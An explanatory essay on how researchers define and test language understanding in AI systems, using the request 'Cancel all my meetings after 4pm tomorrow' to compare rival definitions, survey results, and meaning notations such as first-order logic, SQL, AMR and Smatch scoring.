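# How language understanding is defined and tested in AI systems

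## What there is to understand in a sentence

Natural language understanding is the branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers try to build systems that respond to ordinary language according to its meaning. The work goes back to the 1960s. Early programs each handled one small subject. LUNAR answered questions about moon rocks, and SHRDLU moved blocks around a simulated world at a user's request. Current systems accept requests on almost any subject, but researchers still disagree about what understanding is and how to tell whether a machine has it. The disagreement is easier to follow with an example, so this section starts with one plain sentence and what a human listener does with it.

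Liang (2016) gives the example "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*. The context is the user's calendar, and the right response is to remove meetings from it. A human assistant would probably do this without noticing any difficulty, but it requires working out several things, and a listener can get one right and still get the next wrong.

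### The words and how they fit together

A listener receives only the form of a sentence, the observable side of language, whether as sounds, marks on paper or bytes in a message. Nobody can observe meaning directly, as Porada (2025) points out in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. One command can also take many forms. In the 1990s, Zadrozny, Szummer and colleagues described MINCAL, an IBM system that let people manage an online calendar by speaking to it, in *NL Understanding with a Grammar of Constructions*. They estimated that a user could schedule the same meeting in about 10,000 ways by swapping synonyms, changing the construction or reordering the details.

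The listener also has to group the words. "After 4pm tomorrow" could identify the meetings or give the time to cancel them. Most people hear a description of the meetings and never notice the other reading. But in "Call all my clients after 4pm tomorrow", the same phrase most naturally gives the time for the calls. Grammar allows both groupings in both sentences, and listeners choose between them because they know that meetings have times and clients do not. Zadrozny and colleagues found a similar problem with "Schedule a meeting with Bob" and "Dance a tango with Bob", where Bob goes with the meeting in the first and with the dancing in the second. To keep MINCAL from attaching Bob to the scheduling, its designers gave it a rule that, in calendar matters, people do not modify actions.

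### What the words mean and what they pick out

Each word has a conventional meaning, which is what it means in a language across all its contexts of use. Some words have more than one, and the listener has to choose between them. "Cancel" can mean delete, call off, or offset, as when two errors cancel out.

"My" and "tomorrow" work differently. Philosophers call them indexicals, words whose meaning is fixed but whose reference changes with the occasion. On David Kaplan's influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* sets out, "tomorrow" always refers to the day after the day of the context, whatever day the speaker has in mind. Suppose the user believes that today is Tuesday when it is Wednesday. "Tomorrow" then refers to Thursday, but the user is thinking of Wednesday, so a listener who applies the rule perfectly will clear the wrong day.

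Writing adds a further complication because the writer and the reader may be in different contexts. "Now" on a holiday postcard refers to the time of writing. In a will with the line "if my lawyer is reading this, I am now dead", it refers to the time of reading. If a user types a request containing "tomorrow" at five to midnight and an assistant opens it at eight the next morning, they could easily take the word to mean dates a day apart.

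"My meetings" could mean the meetings that the user called or every meeting that the user has agreed to attend. A sample request in *Natural Language Decomposition and Interpretation of Complex Utterances* (2023) avoids the ambiguity with the words "that I created". Most people leave such details out, and the difference can matter because an organiser who cancels a meeting usually cancels it for everybody.

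Once the references are resolved, the listener can work out an expression's denotation, which is the thing, set, truth value or answer that it picks out in a given situation. In Liang's example, "prime" denotes the set {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …}, "less than 10" denotes the numbers below ten, and "primes less than 10" denotes the numbers in both sets, {2, 3, 5, 7}. The denotation of the whole comes from the denotations of its parts. Philosophers call this principle compositionality and often credit it to the logician Gottlob Frege. Liang is interested in programs that turn sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that a computer can evaluate in this way.

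The calendar request yields to the same treatment. Suppose the user's calendar holds four entries:

- tomorrow, 2pm: staff meeting
- tomorrow, 4.30pm: budget review
- tomorrow, 5.30pm: dentist
- next Monday, 10am: planning meeting

"My meetings" covers the staff meeting, the budget review, the planning meeting and possibly the dentist. "After 4pm tomorrow" covers every time later than that moment. Both phrases apply to the budget review, possibly the dentist, and next Monday's planning meeting. Yet hardly any listener would cancel the planning meeting, even though it takes place after 4pm tomorrow. People routinely narrow words like "all" and "every" to the things under discussion. A first-grade teacher who says that every student has a pencil means the students in that class. Philosophers disagree about whether this narrowing is part of what the sentence itself expresses or only part of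 what the speaker communicates by using it.

If the calendar were different, the request would have a different denotation but the same conventional meaning. An assistant can understand the request before opening the calendar, much as a person can understand a question about the largest prime below ten before working out that the answer is seven.

### What follows from the request

A listener also draws inferences, which are further conclusions based on the words and whatever else the listener knows. Commands don't quite fit logicians' usual definition of a valid inference, in which the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, because a command is neither true nor false. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, describes a common solution, which is to replace truth with satisfaction. "Don't enter" is satisfied if the addressee stays out and violated if the addressee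 goes in.

The request and the fact that the budget review is a meeting at 4.30 tomorrow together imply that the assistant should cancel the budget review. Any assistant would make this inference without thinking, but logicians have found it harder to account for. Vranas wrote that the literature contained no satisfactory definition of validity for arguments whose premises combine commands with statements of fact.

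Other inferences concern the user's beliefs. The request presupposes that the user has meetings late tomorrow, just as one might say that "Kiss Paul's sister", an example from Vranas, presupposes that Paul has a sister. If the calendar shows no meetings then, a good assistant will mention it, because the user may be thinking of another day.

An action can also satisfy a request in Vranas's sense without being what the user wanted. If a user asks an assistant to cancel every meeting after 4pm tomorrow, wiping the entire calendar satisfies the request, because it cancels those meetings too. The user never said to keep the 2pm staff meeting, but listeners infer it, since somebody who wanted the whole day clear would have asked for that.

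### What the speaker wants

The user's communicative intent is what the user wants to get across or bring about by using the sentence on this occasion. It can differ greatly from the conventional meaning of the words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), one person invites another to lunch and gets the reply "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for." The reply is a refusal, though it doesn't mention lunch. Commands can also be phrased as statements, so MINCAL treated sentences that began "I'd like to" or "Leora wants you to" as orders.

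English does not settle whether the dentist's appointment counts as a meeting. Two people do meet, by arrangement, at a set time, but people who keep calendars often contrast "meetings" with "appointments". *Natural Language Decomposition and Interpretation of Complex Utterances* gives an example in which the user wants to find meetings that conflict with a doctor's appointment and move them until after it, so the appointment is plainly not among the things to be moved.

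Two users with identical calendars might send the same request to clear the afternoon. One has a flight at six, so the dentist appointment has to be cancelled along with the budget review. The other has a toothache and is clearing the afternoon to get to the dentist. The request has the same form and conventional meaning in both cases, and an assistant that checks the calendar will find the same entries, but the right action differs because the users want different things.

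To choose the right meaning, a listener needs facts that the sentence does not contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds, including who is speaking and when, what the speaker hopes to achieve, which beliefs the speaker and listener share, and what they have been talking about. A secretary who has worked for the speaker for ten years already knows most of this. A listener who doesn't can guess or ask. The program MINCAL asked, at least about small things, such as "Morning or afternoon?" when a user scheduled a meeting "at 8".

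### Language models and benchmarks

The listener is now often a language model, a system that developers train to predict text, usually the next word or word fragment. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* recounts how researchers earlier tried to write down by hand the facts and rules a machine would need. In training, a program runs through an enormous quantity of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every word or fragment that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the actual continuation more probable. After this stage the model simply continues text, so it might well follow the calendar request with a second request, as if filling out a list. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. They then have the model write its own responses, collect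 ratings from people, other models or automatic checks, and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Many developers also connect the model to other software, so that its output can include an instruction to a calendar program.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Often, people label a collection of sentences with the right answers, and a system's score is how closely its answers match theirs. In the tests that Porada studies, the labels mark which expressions refer to the same person or thing. A benchmark for calendar requests might contain five hundred requests, each with a sample calendar and a list of the entries that should remain afterwards. The score would be the share of calendars that come out right. Whoever writes the answer key has to decide whether the dentist appointment should remain before any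 system takes the test.

### Three questions

More than a billion people now use AI systems, mostly by typing or speaking ordinary sentences. A button has an effect that a programmer fixed in advance, but a request to cancel all meetings leaves the listener to work out the day, what "all" covers and the purpose of the request. The user seldom sees how a system has filled in these details. The user can read a written reply and object to it, but if the system also sends the cancellations, the other people invited to a budget review may get the notice before anyone has checked. How much of this work to hand over depends partly on whether a system that handles familiar requests will also handle an unfamiliar one, which is hard to judge without some idea of what the system was doing in the familiar cases.

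Understanding a sentence raises three questions. The first is whether understanding means recovering the speaker's intent, drawing the right inferences, or acting correctly, such as by cancelling the right meetings, and whether it requires anything more. The second is how to record a sentence's meaning precisely enough that a computer can use the record and two people working separately would write the same one. The third is how to tell whether a system has grasped the meaning, since a system relying on a habit that happens to work might cancel the same meetings as one that understands the request.

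## Rival definitions of understanding

Researchers disagree about what counts as understanding a sentence. Some say that listeners understand when they recover what the speaker meant. Others define understanding as a set of abilities, as building a mental model of the situation described, as competence in using a language, or as a conscious experience. A good human assistant who hears "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" satisfies all of these definitions, which is probably why people seldom have to choose between them. A machine might satisfy only some of them.

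### Recovering the speaker's intent

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a formal version of the idea that to understand is to work out what the speaker wants to get across. They treat meaning as a relation, which in mathematics is simply a set of pairs. Let E be the expressions of a natural language and I the communicative intents that people can have. The meaning relation is then

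M ⊆ E × I

where E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, and M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand is to retrieve i given e.

Bender and Koller define conventional meaning as a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of conventional meanings. Linguists disagree about what the members of S look like, and Bender and Koller don't choose among their theories. They require only that a conventional meaning s have some interpretation, such as a way of testing whether it is true in a model of the world.

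The same expression e can carry many communicative intents i, so the expression alone does not determine what the speaker means. A listener works out the conventional meaning s from e, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer i. A user with a flight at six and a user with a toothache can send the same e, with the same s, and mean different things by it. Bender and Koller borrow another example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." A listener has to infer that "China trip" here means a person who has recently been to China, a sense not found in dictionaries.

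Under this definition, communicative intents are always about something outside language, but that can be as abstract as a bank account or a file system, so a calendar qualifies. Bender and Koller also separate intent from truth, since speakers lie and make mistakes, and a listener can understand a false statement. Their well-known argument that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning is based on these definitions.

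The definition is hard to apply when nobody in particular is speaking. If a scheduling program sends "Your 4.30 has moved to 5", the person who reads it seems to understand it, although the program may have intended nothing. A defender of the definition could attribute the intent to the programmers, or say that the reader has grasped only the conventional meaning. Either reply is reasonable, but the second concedes that much of what people ordinarily call understanding can happen when there is no intent to retrieve.

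### Having certain abilities

In *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), Bieger and Thórisson propose four tests that judge understanding of any kind by what someone can do. Their running example is an electronic circuit that adds binary numbers. Someone who understands the circuit can predict its behaviour, which includes reasoning backwards: if an AND gate outputs a 1, both its inputs were 1. Such a person can also achieve goals with the circuit, such as setting one output to 1 before a deadline, and can explain it. The fourth test is to recreate the circuit, which means producing a model that leaves no aspect of it unexplained. In Bieger and Thórisson's view, testing only prediction is the least thorough evaluation, and each further test improves it.

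Bieger and Thórisson treat these tests as evidence of understanding, which they define as having accurate models of how a thing's parts relate to one another and to everything else. A technician might know exactly what the adder contributes to a larger machine without knowing how it works inside.

Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, makes the tests themselves the definition. Zappa writes about scientific knowledge bases, which are collections of facts that software can query, and holds that a machine understands a statement to the degree that it can do five things. Applied to the statement "The budget review is at 4.30 tomorrow", they would look something like this:

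- **Check** it against constraints and against what the machine already holds, and give a verdict with a reason. The machine might report a clash with the user's train.
- **Connect** its terms to things already on record, so that "the budget review" leads to a particular calendar entry.
- **Derive** consequences from it and keep a record of how. If the user wants everything after 4pm cancelled, the review goes.
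- **Act** on it by running the operations that belong to its terms, such as moving or deleting the entry.
- **Delimit** it by reporting how complete, recent and reliable the machine's information is, and refusing questions that fall outside it.

Delimiting seldom appears in other definitions, but it matters in practice. If a system clears one calendar without knowing whether the user keeps a second, it would pass the other tests but could still leave the user double-booked.

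Explanation is a separate item in Bieger and Thórisson's tests but not in Zappa's, and only Zappa's list includes delimiting. *On True Language Understanding* (Ho and Wang, 2019) lists just two abilities, recognising an instance of a concept and producing one on request. By this definition, a system understands "move" if it can tell when an object has moved and can move one when asked. Apart from each author's purpose, there is no obvious basis for calling one list correct and the others wrong.

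### Building a mental model

*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a distinction between shallow and deep understanding with the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." A reader may imagine him scraping the glue off with a knife or pressing the two pieces together, though the sentence mentions neither.

Shallow understanding is building a representation of the words based solely on knowledge of patterns of language use. A reader recognises the words, works out how they fit together and forms a representation abstract enough to stay the same across paraphrases and even languages. Deep understanding is building rich mental models of the people, objects, places and situations that the words describe. These models may draw on knowledge of the world, personal memories, or what things look like and how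 actions feel. Psychologists had already studied one kind, the situation model, which includes who is involved, where they are, what they want, and how events are related in time and by cause.

Casto and colleagues connect the distinction to the brain. A network of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes responds when people listen to speech, read or talk, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. They argue that this core language system reaches only shallow understanding, and that deeper understanding requires it to pass information to regions with other functions, a step they call exportation.

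Part of their evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. The language regions respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". This suggests that what these regions compute does not depend on whether a sentence makes sense. Severe damage to these regions can also leave a person's grasp of concepts intact.

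The best evidence for exportation comes from sentences about other people's thoughts. A separate set of brain regions, the theory-of-mind network, responds strongly when people read a story and have to infer what a character believes, but not when they do a logically similar task about a physical representation. It responds even when participants only read, with no question to answer. It also responds to silent films that call for the same kind of inference, so it is not simply part of the language system.

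The paper acknowledges that the evidence beyond this case is patchier. In a well-known 2004 experiment, reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas overlapping or next to those that control the mouth, arm and leg. Researchers still dispute when such activation occurs and whether understanding needs it, and other results of this type have failed to replicate. Activity in the right region doesn't prove that a reader has understood, because a distracted reader can try to build a model and fail. The paper adds that there is no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour, which would be needed to show that its hypothesis is false.

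Even if the hypothesis is wrong and people build their situation models inside the language network, building them would still be deep understanding under this definition. This makes the definition useful for machines, which have no brain. Casto and colleagues give GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a clear example of a system that processed language only shallowly. They leave open whether an artificial system needs added components to understand more deeply, and note that later models trained only on text can develop separate internal specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking.

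### Using language competently

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considered how a teacher can tell that a pupil has learned to read. The teacher checks whether the pupil produces the right words for various texts that the pupil could not have memorised. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* extends this idea to understanding and sets two conditions. The network must perform genuinely linguistic tasks at or close to the human level, and it must be flexible enough to handle new inputs and to learn new kinds of task with modest training.

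The article takes its notion of a linguistic task from the philosopher Charles Taylor. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" to get a banana isn't performing a linguistic task, because its success can be described without mentioning language. Translation is a linguistic task, because one can't say what makes a translation correct without talking about language. The article also requires flexibility, so a program that translates Chinese into English as well as a person, but produces gibberish in the other direction and can't answer simple questions about a Chinese text, does not count as understanding Chinese.

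By this standard, a program that only cleared the right calendar entries would be in the same position as the ape, because its success can be described by listing the entries it removed. On the ability view, the program would earn at least some credit for acting correctly.

The definition does not depend on what happens inside the system. A pupil who keeps correctly extending the series 2, 4, 8, 16 is following the rule, however she represents it to herself. According to the article, though, most Wittgenstein scholars may hold a stricter view, which adds a normative requirement that in practice only humans can meet, so no AI system could qualify however well it performed.

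In December 2022 the article did not credit existing models with understanding language, mainly because of their mistakes. Google's 2018 model BERT, for example, gave almost identical completions for "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". The article predicted that later models would probably overcome such problems, and current ones rarely make mistakes on sentences that simple. Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) is about what linguists can learn from the models, but on the use view, its title comes close to saying that the models understand language.

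### Having the experience of understanding

People usually notice a difference between hearing a language they know and hearing one they don't, even if they don't respond. On the experience view, understanding requires some conscious experience of this kind. The Wittgensteinian article attributes this requirement to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and John Searle. Searle also devised the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

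Ho and Wang describe an exchange that shows the view's appeal. A person tells a robot "I am happy", and it replies that it doesn't know how happiness feels but knows what the person is likely to do. The person might answer, "You don't really understand me." Ho and Wang set aside the question of subjective feeling and suggest giving the robot an internal sensor that detects when it is in the relevant state.

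However, the feeling of understanding can be mistaken. One of Casto and colleagues' opening examples is "More people have been to Russia than I have," which many readers take in easily before noticing that it doesn't make sense. So the feeling cannot be sufficient for understanding. A supporter can still claim that it is necessary, but must then explain how anyone could check whether a machine has it. People normally assume that others have experiences partly because they are built alike, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a computer.

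### Four hard cases

This table applies the definitions to the same four cases to make them easier to compare. Three of the cases are people who most of us would say understand at least something, and in the fourth there is little to understand. Most of the verdicts are inferred from the definitions, not stated by their authors.

| Understanding as | Paralysed listener | Blind person using colour words | Fluent reader of nonsense | Recipe follower who doesn't know why it works |
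|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering intent | Yes | Yes, almost always | Only if the reader knows why someone wrote it | Yes |
| Abilities | Fails tests that need a response | Most of them | A few | Can act, can't explain |
| Mental model | Yes | Yes, without the visual part | Shallow only | Yes, with gaps in the causes |
| Competent use | Yes, if unexercised competence counts | Yes | Understands English | Yes |
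| Experience | Yes | Of the sentence, not of the colour | Possibly | Yes |

Suppose a woman hears normally but cannot move at all, even her eyes, so she can't carry out a request, answer a question or explain anything. If understanding is the same thing as passing Zappa's tests, she lost some of it when she lost her movement, though Zappa wrote the tests for machines and may not want to apply them to her. Her case is easier for Bieger and Thórisson to explain because they treat tests as evidence of understanding. They point out that a system can have accurate models and still fail for another reason, such as being unable to produce the required output. An evaluator would then lack evidence about whether the woman understands, but she could still understand.

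A defender of the ability view could also reply that she still has the abilities but can't exercise them. I think most people would find this natural, but it shifts the definition from behaviour to whatever inside her would produce it if she could move. That is close to the mental-model view. It also suggests looking for evidence in the brain, since the theory-of-mind network responds in people who are only reading a story.

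A man blind from birth knows that ripe tomatoes are red, that drivers stop at red lights and that orange is closer to red than to green. If a friend says "I've put your tea in the red mug", he can work out what she means and ask which mug that is. He can talk about colour all his life without anyone objecting, but he can't sort paint samples by looking at them. Ho and Wang say that a colour-blind person can never truly understand the sensation of the colours she cannot see, and they would presumably say the same of him.

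Ho and Wang also say that a robot with a salt sensor can truly understand "saltiness" once people and the robot agree on the label. By that standard, a blind man with a phone app that speaks colours aloud seems to understand "red" as well as the robot understands "saltiness". The app gives him information about red but no experience of it. That is a reason for the experience view to treat him differently from a sighted speaker, but Ho and Wang have set experience aside. He can meet Casto and colleagues' definition more easily. On their definition, a mental model *may* include perceptual representations but doesn't have to, so he can build a detailed model of a kitchen with a red mug in it, as sighted people who have no mental imagery presumably do.

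A fluent reader can read "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" aloud with perfect intonation, identify its subject, and translate it into French. On Casto and colleagues' account, this is shallow understanding without deep understanding, and the scans support that description. The reader also gets some credit on Zappa's tests, at least if they notice that nothing can be both colourless and green. The intent view gives the most surprising result, because Noam Chomsky made up the sentence to show that grammatical sentences can be meaningless. A linguist who knows this recovers his intent completely, while someone who struggles to imagine a sleeping idea does not. The use view barely applies to this particular sentence because it defines what it is to understand a language, and the reader plainly understands English.

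A home baker can follow "knead for ten minutes, then leave for an hour" and make a good loaf without knowing what gluten is. The recipe's author wanted the reader to knead and wait, so the baker has recovered the intent. The baker can also predict that the dough will rise, but can't explain why and may not know what to change in a colder kitchen. Bieger and Thórisson would call this a partial understanding of bread. It would be odd to call it a partial understanding of the recipe, since the baker could paraphrase or translate every sentence. The definitions disagree here largely because one concerns what somebody said about bread and the other concerns bread itself, although a listener often needs to understand something about bread to work out what was said.

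### What researchers said in surveys

In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language technology. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), they report the answers of 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The figure rose to 67% for models that also had access to images, sensor readings or the like.

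The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer based on how they thought researchers should use the word. Many complained that this made the questions harder, but only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed. Respondents also knew the field was divided, guessing on average that 49% would agree. Men agreed more often than women (58% against 37%), and people in the United States more often than people in Europe (61% against 31%). More than half of all respondents worked in the United States, so in a sample that matched the field more closely, less than half might well have agreed.

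Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, in principle, measure understanding. Some respondents must therefore have believed that a model could acquire understanding from text but that text-only tests could not measure it. Those beliefs are compatible if understanding is a mental model or an experience. They are harder to reconcile with the use view, on which a sufficiently varied conversation should be enough to show whether a model understands.

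A later survey suggests that opinion has shifted, though it asked a different question. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields about intelligence between November 2024 and January 2025. When asked which criteria on a list current systems lacked, 36% chose language understanding, again without being given a definition. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues interpret this as a change from the even split of 2022.

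The comparison is loose because the earlier question was about what some model could achieve in principle, and the later one was about existing systems. Leaving a box unticked is also weaker than saying that a system has the quality. Højer and colleagues found that 47% did not tick embodiment as something ChatGPT lacks, although it clearly has no body. Still, 63% ticked consciousness, so more than a quarter of respondents must have ticked consciousness but not understanding. Few of those people can have been confident that understanding requires experience. These results don't show what researchers think of the much stronger systems of 2026.

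### Whether the dispute is only about a word

One way to test whether people disagree about more than a word is to stop using the word and see what disagreement remains. Everyone accepts that the baker can make bread and can't explain fermentation, so they disagree only about what to call this. The cases of the paralysed woman and the blind man are much the same, as long as nobody doubts the facts about them.

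People who agree not to use the word "understand" can still disagree about whether a language model keeps track of the situation in a story, whether its abilities would hold up on unfamiliar requests, whether text alone can connect words to the world, and whether the model experiences anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may lack understanding on accounts that require a mental model if it has no satisfactory internal representation of the world. The choice of definition determines whether a model needs such a representation to count as understanding, but not whether it has one.

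In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. Bender and Koller make a similar complaint about papers that describe models as comprehending text. They argue that such papers overclaim if they use the word in its ordinary sense, and should define it if they use it in a technical sense. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the public finds it natural to assume that a person must understand in order to predict, but researchers disagree about whether a language model must. A reader who sees "understands" in a headline may therefore infer abilities that nobody has tested.

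Some of the disagreement goes away if understanding comes in degrees. Zappa defines it that way, and for Bieger and Thórisson a system understands better as its models get closer to the thing modelled. Understanding can also vary within the same listener. Casto and colleagues suggest that a person probably processes a doctor's description of the treatments for a disease more deeply after being diagnosed with it than before. The use view seems to need a threshold, since it requires performance near the human level, but a threshold is compatible with degrees of understanding.

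Treating understanding as a matter of degree won't settle matters, though, because there may be several scales. The baker understands the recipe better than a food chemist who can't read the language it's written in, and the chemist understands bread better than the baker. A language model trained only to predict text typically assigns ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities than grammatical ones, so researchers can infer a judgment of grammar from its probabilities. Yet Lupyan reports that such models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. People who have one of these abilities often have the other, so a single word serves well enough for both, but these models seem to have only the first.

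In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) suggest that AI researchers may have built machines with their own forms of understanding, which they compare to new species in a "larger zoo of related concepts". They call for scientific methods that can reveal how different kinds of intelligence work and what each is good at. They also take seriously the possibility that attributing understanding to these systems is a category error that mistakes associations between words for associations between words and experience. Later works disagree about their position. *Understanding Large Language Models* credits them with an account of understanding as causal knowledge of concepts, while *Understanding Understanding* (2024) maintains that they offer no definition of their own.

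*Understanding Understanding* proposes a framework in which researchers specify which questions a system has to answer, which answers are acceptable and what explanations it must give. Two researchers who specified these differently could still reach opposite verdicts on the same system, but they could at least identify the question on which they disagreed.

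## Writing down what a sentence means

A meaning representation is a structure that records a sentence's meaning in a special notation. Researchers need pairs of sentences and representations to train and test semantic parsers, which are programs that translate sentences into representations. A program that translates French into English can be trained on millions of sentences that people have already translated for their own reasons, but people don't ordinarily write down the meanings of sentences. Meanings aren't observable, so before anyone can create these pairs, someone has to invent a notation, decide which parts of the meaning it will record, and teach other people to use it.

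According to Liang, Richard Montague, the logician who pioneered formal semantics, saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial ones that logicians use. If he was right, a rich enough logic could record much of what sentences mean. People who build datasets seldom use such a detailed notation, because the annotators who write the representations would have to learn each extra detail and could get it wrong.

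### One sentence in three notations

Take the sentence "Every doctor visited a school." In first-order logic, the standard textbook notation for statements about objects and the relations between them, it could look like this:

∀x (doctor(x) → ∃y (school(y) ∧ visited(x, y)))

In words: for every x, if x is a doctor, then there is some y such that y is a school and x visited y. This formula allows each doctor to have gone to a different school. The English sentence can also mean that all the doctors went to the same one, and to record that meaning the symbols for "every" and "some" have to change places:

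∃y (school(y) ∧ ∀x (doctor(x) → visited(x, y)))

Linguists call this a difference in quantifier scope. A formula in first-order logic can't leave the scope open, so the annotator has to choose, even if the speaker gave no clue. The past tense appears only in the name "visited", which is an arbitrary label to a computer. An annotator could restore the tense by adding times to the formula and stating that the visit happened before now, but this makes every formula longer. First-order logic is also awkward for some ordinary questions. Liang's example is "How many primes are less than 10?", which requires building a set and counting it, so researchers add devices from a richer system called lambda calculus.

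A database query does a narrower job, which is to check the sentence against a particular set of tables. Suppose a health authority has one table of doctors and another of school visits. In SQL, the language that most such databases use, the query might be:

```sql
SELECT NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM doctors d
  WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM school_visits v
    WHERE v.doctor_id = d.id))
```

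The query searches for a doctor with no school visit and returns "true" if there isn't one. This matches the reading in which the doctors may have visited different schools. If the authority's table also includes planned visits, a visit booked for next week will count, so the query doesn't capture the sentence's tense unless the annotator adds a date comparison. "Doctor" means anyone on the authority's list. Like the first formula, the query is true if the list is empty, but most people who heard the sentence would assume there were some doctors.

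Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which a group of researchers introduced in 2013, is meant for sentences on any subject. An AMR is a graph, a network of concepts joined by labelled links, and people usually write it as indented text:

```
(v / visit-01
   :ARG0 (d / doctor
      :mod (e / every))
   :ARG1 (s / school))
```

The single letters are names for points in the graph, and the word after each slash is the concept at that point. "Visit-01" is a numbered sense of "visit" in PropBank, a dictionary that lists the participants for each sense of a word. Here ARG0 is the visitor and ARG1 is the place visited. "Every" is attached to "doctor", so the graph is the same whether the doctors went to one school or several.

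AMR also leaves out tense, on purpose. Wein, Donatelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spanish Abstract Meaning Representation*, explain that AMR for English strips away number, definiteness, tense, word class and word order to get at the core of a sentence. As a result, "The doctor visited a school" and "A doctor visits the schools" have identical graphs. On the other hand, AMR can make explicit something that the English leaves to the listener. This is the graph for a stock example, "The boy wants to go":

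```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-01
      :ARG0 b))
```

The letter b appears twice because the boy is both the one who wants something and the one who would go, although the sentence mentions him only once.

None of the three notations, as used here, records tone or purpose. A mayor might say "Every doctor visited a school" to boast about the local health service, and a hospital manager might say it to explain why the wards were empty. The formula, query and graph would be the same for both speakers.

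Researchers have proposed extending AMR to cover what it lacks. *Widely Interpretable Semantic Representation* (Feng, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) cites proposals for adding tense, quantifier scope and speech acts, which are things people do by saying something, such as promising or ordering. The most ambitious extension is Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), which Wein and colleagues describe as an attempt to accommodate a wider range of languages, including those for which researchers have little data. UMR also has labels for whether an event is complete, how events relate in time across a whole document, and how certain the speaker is of them. These labels record more of the meaning, but each one gives annotators another decision to make.

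### Choosing what to leave out

Liang gives an example of a much more drastic omission. A flight-booking system receives the sentence "I'm in Boston and would like to go to Portland", and the logical form that its designers want is

flight ⊓ from.Boston ⊓ to.Portland

where ⊓ takes the overlap between sets. The formula picks out everything that is a flight, leaves from Boston and goes to Portland. Liang says that this is certainly not the sentence's full linguistic meaning, but it is enough for the task.

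The formula omits that the speaker is in Boston now, and it turns a wish into a description of some flights. The annotator adds "flight", which the sentence doesn't mention, because the system handles only flights. For a bus company, the same sentence would need a different formula. If the speaker said it to a friend about to drive to Maine, it would probably be a request for a lift. The annotator may also have to decide whether "Portland" is the city in Maine or the one in Oregon.

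A system can run this formula and show the user some flights, which it can't do with an AMR graph alone. AMR covers sentences on every subject, but Liang pointed out that somebody still has to connect, for example, "population of X" with "number of people living in X". He considered it an open problem to design a general representation that would support many tasks.

Another approach, described by Kim and Schubert (2019) in *A Type-coherent, Expressive Representation as an Initial Step to Language Understanding*, is a notation that leaves quantifier scope, word senses and what pronouns refer to for later. An annotator who writes down "weak creature" doesn't have to pick from the dozen or so senses of "weak" in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. The annotator does have to record the role of each phrase. "For me" describes the puppy in "This puppy is for me", but it modifies the action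 when somebody asks a friend to dial a number "for me".

Three annotators using this notation reached an average agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, on the annotations they felt confident about. That is a good score, though leaving out the less confident annotations probably raised it. A person or program must still work out the scope, word senses and what the pronouns refer to before a computer can draw most conclusions from the annotations.

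### How closely two annotators agree

If two people independently write different representations for the same sentence, one or both may be wrong, or the sentence or the notation may allow both. Researchers therefore ask several people to annotate the same sentences and measure inter-annotator agreement. For AMR they generally use Smatch, a score that Shu Cai and Kevin Knight published in 2013.

Smatch breaks each graph into triples, which are its smallest statements. The graph for "The boy wants to go" has six:

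- w is an instance of "want-01"
- b is an instance of "boy"
- g is an instance of "go-01"
- the ARG0 of w is b
- the ARG1 of w is g
- the ARG0 of g is b

Another annotator might have used different letters, so the program looks for the way of pairing up the letters that produces the most matches. If M triples match, and the graphs have A and B triples in total, then

Smatch = 2M / (A + B)

If the second annotator forgets to record that the boy is the one who would go, their graph has five triples, all of which match, so the score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 5) = 0.91. The table shows this and three other comparisons.

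| First graph | Second graph | Matching triples | Smatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy wants to go | The same, without who goes | 5 (of 6 and 5) | 0.91 |
| The boy wants to go | The boy wants to leave | 5 (of 6 and 6) | 0.83 |
| The boy wants to go | The boy refuses to go | 5 (of 6 and 6) | 0.83 |
| The boy doesn't want to go | The boy wants to go | 6 (of 7 and 6) | 0.92 |

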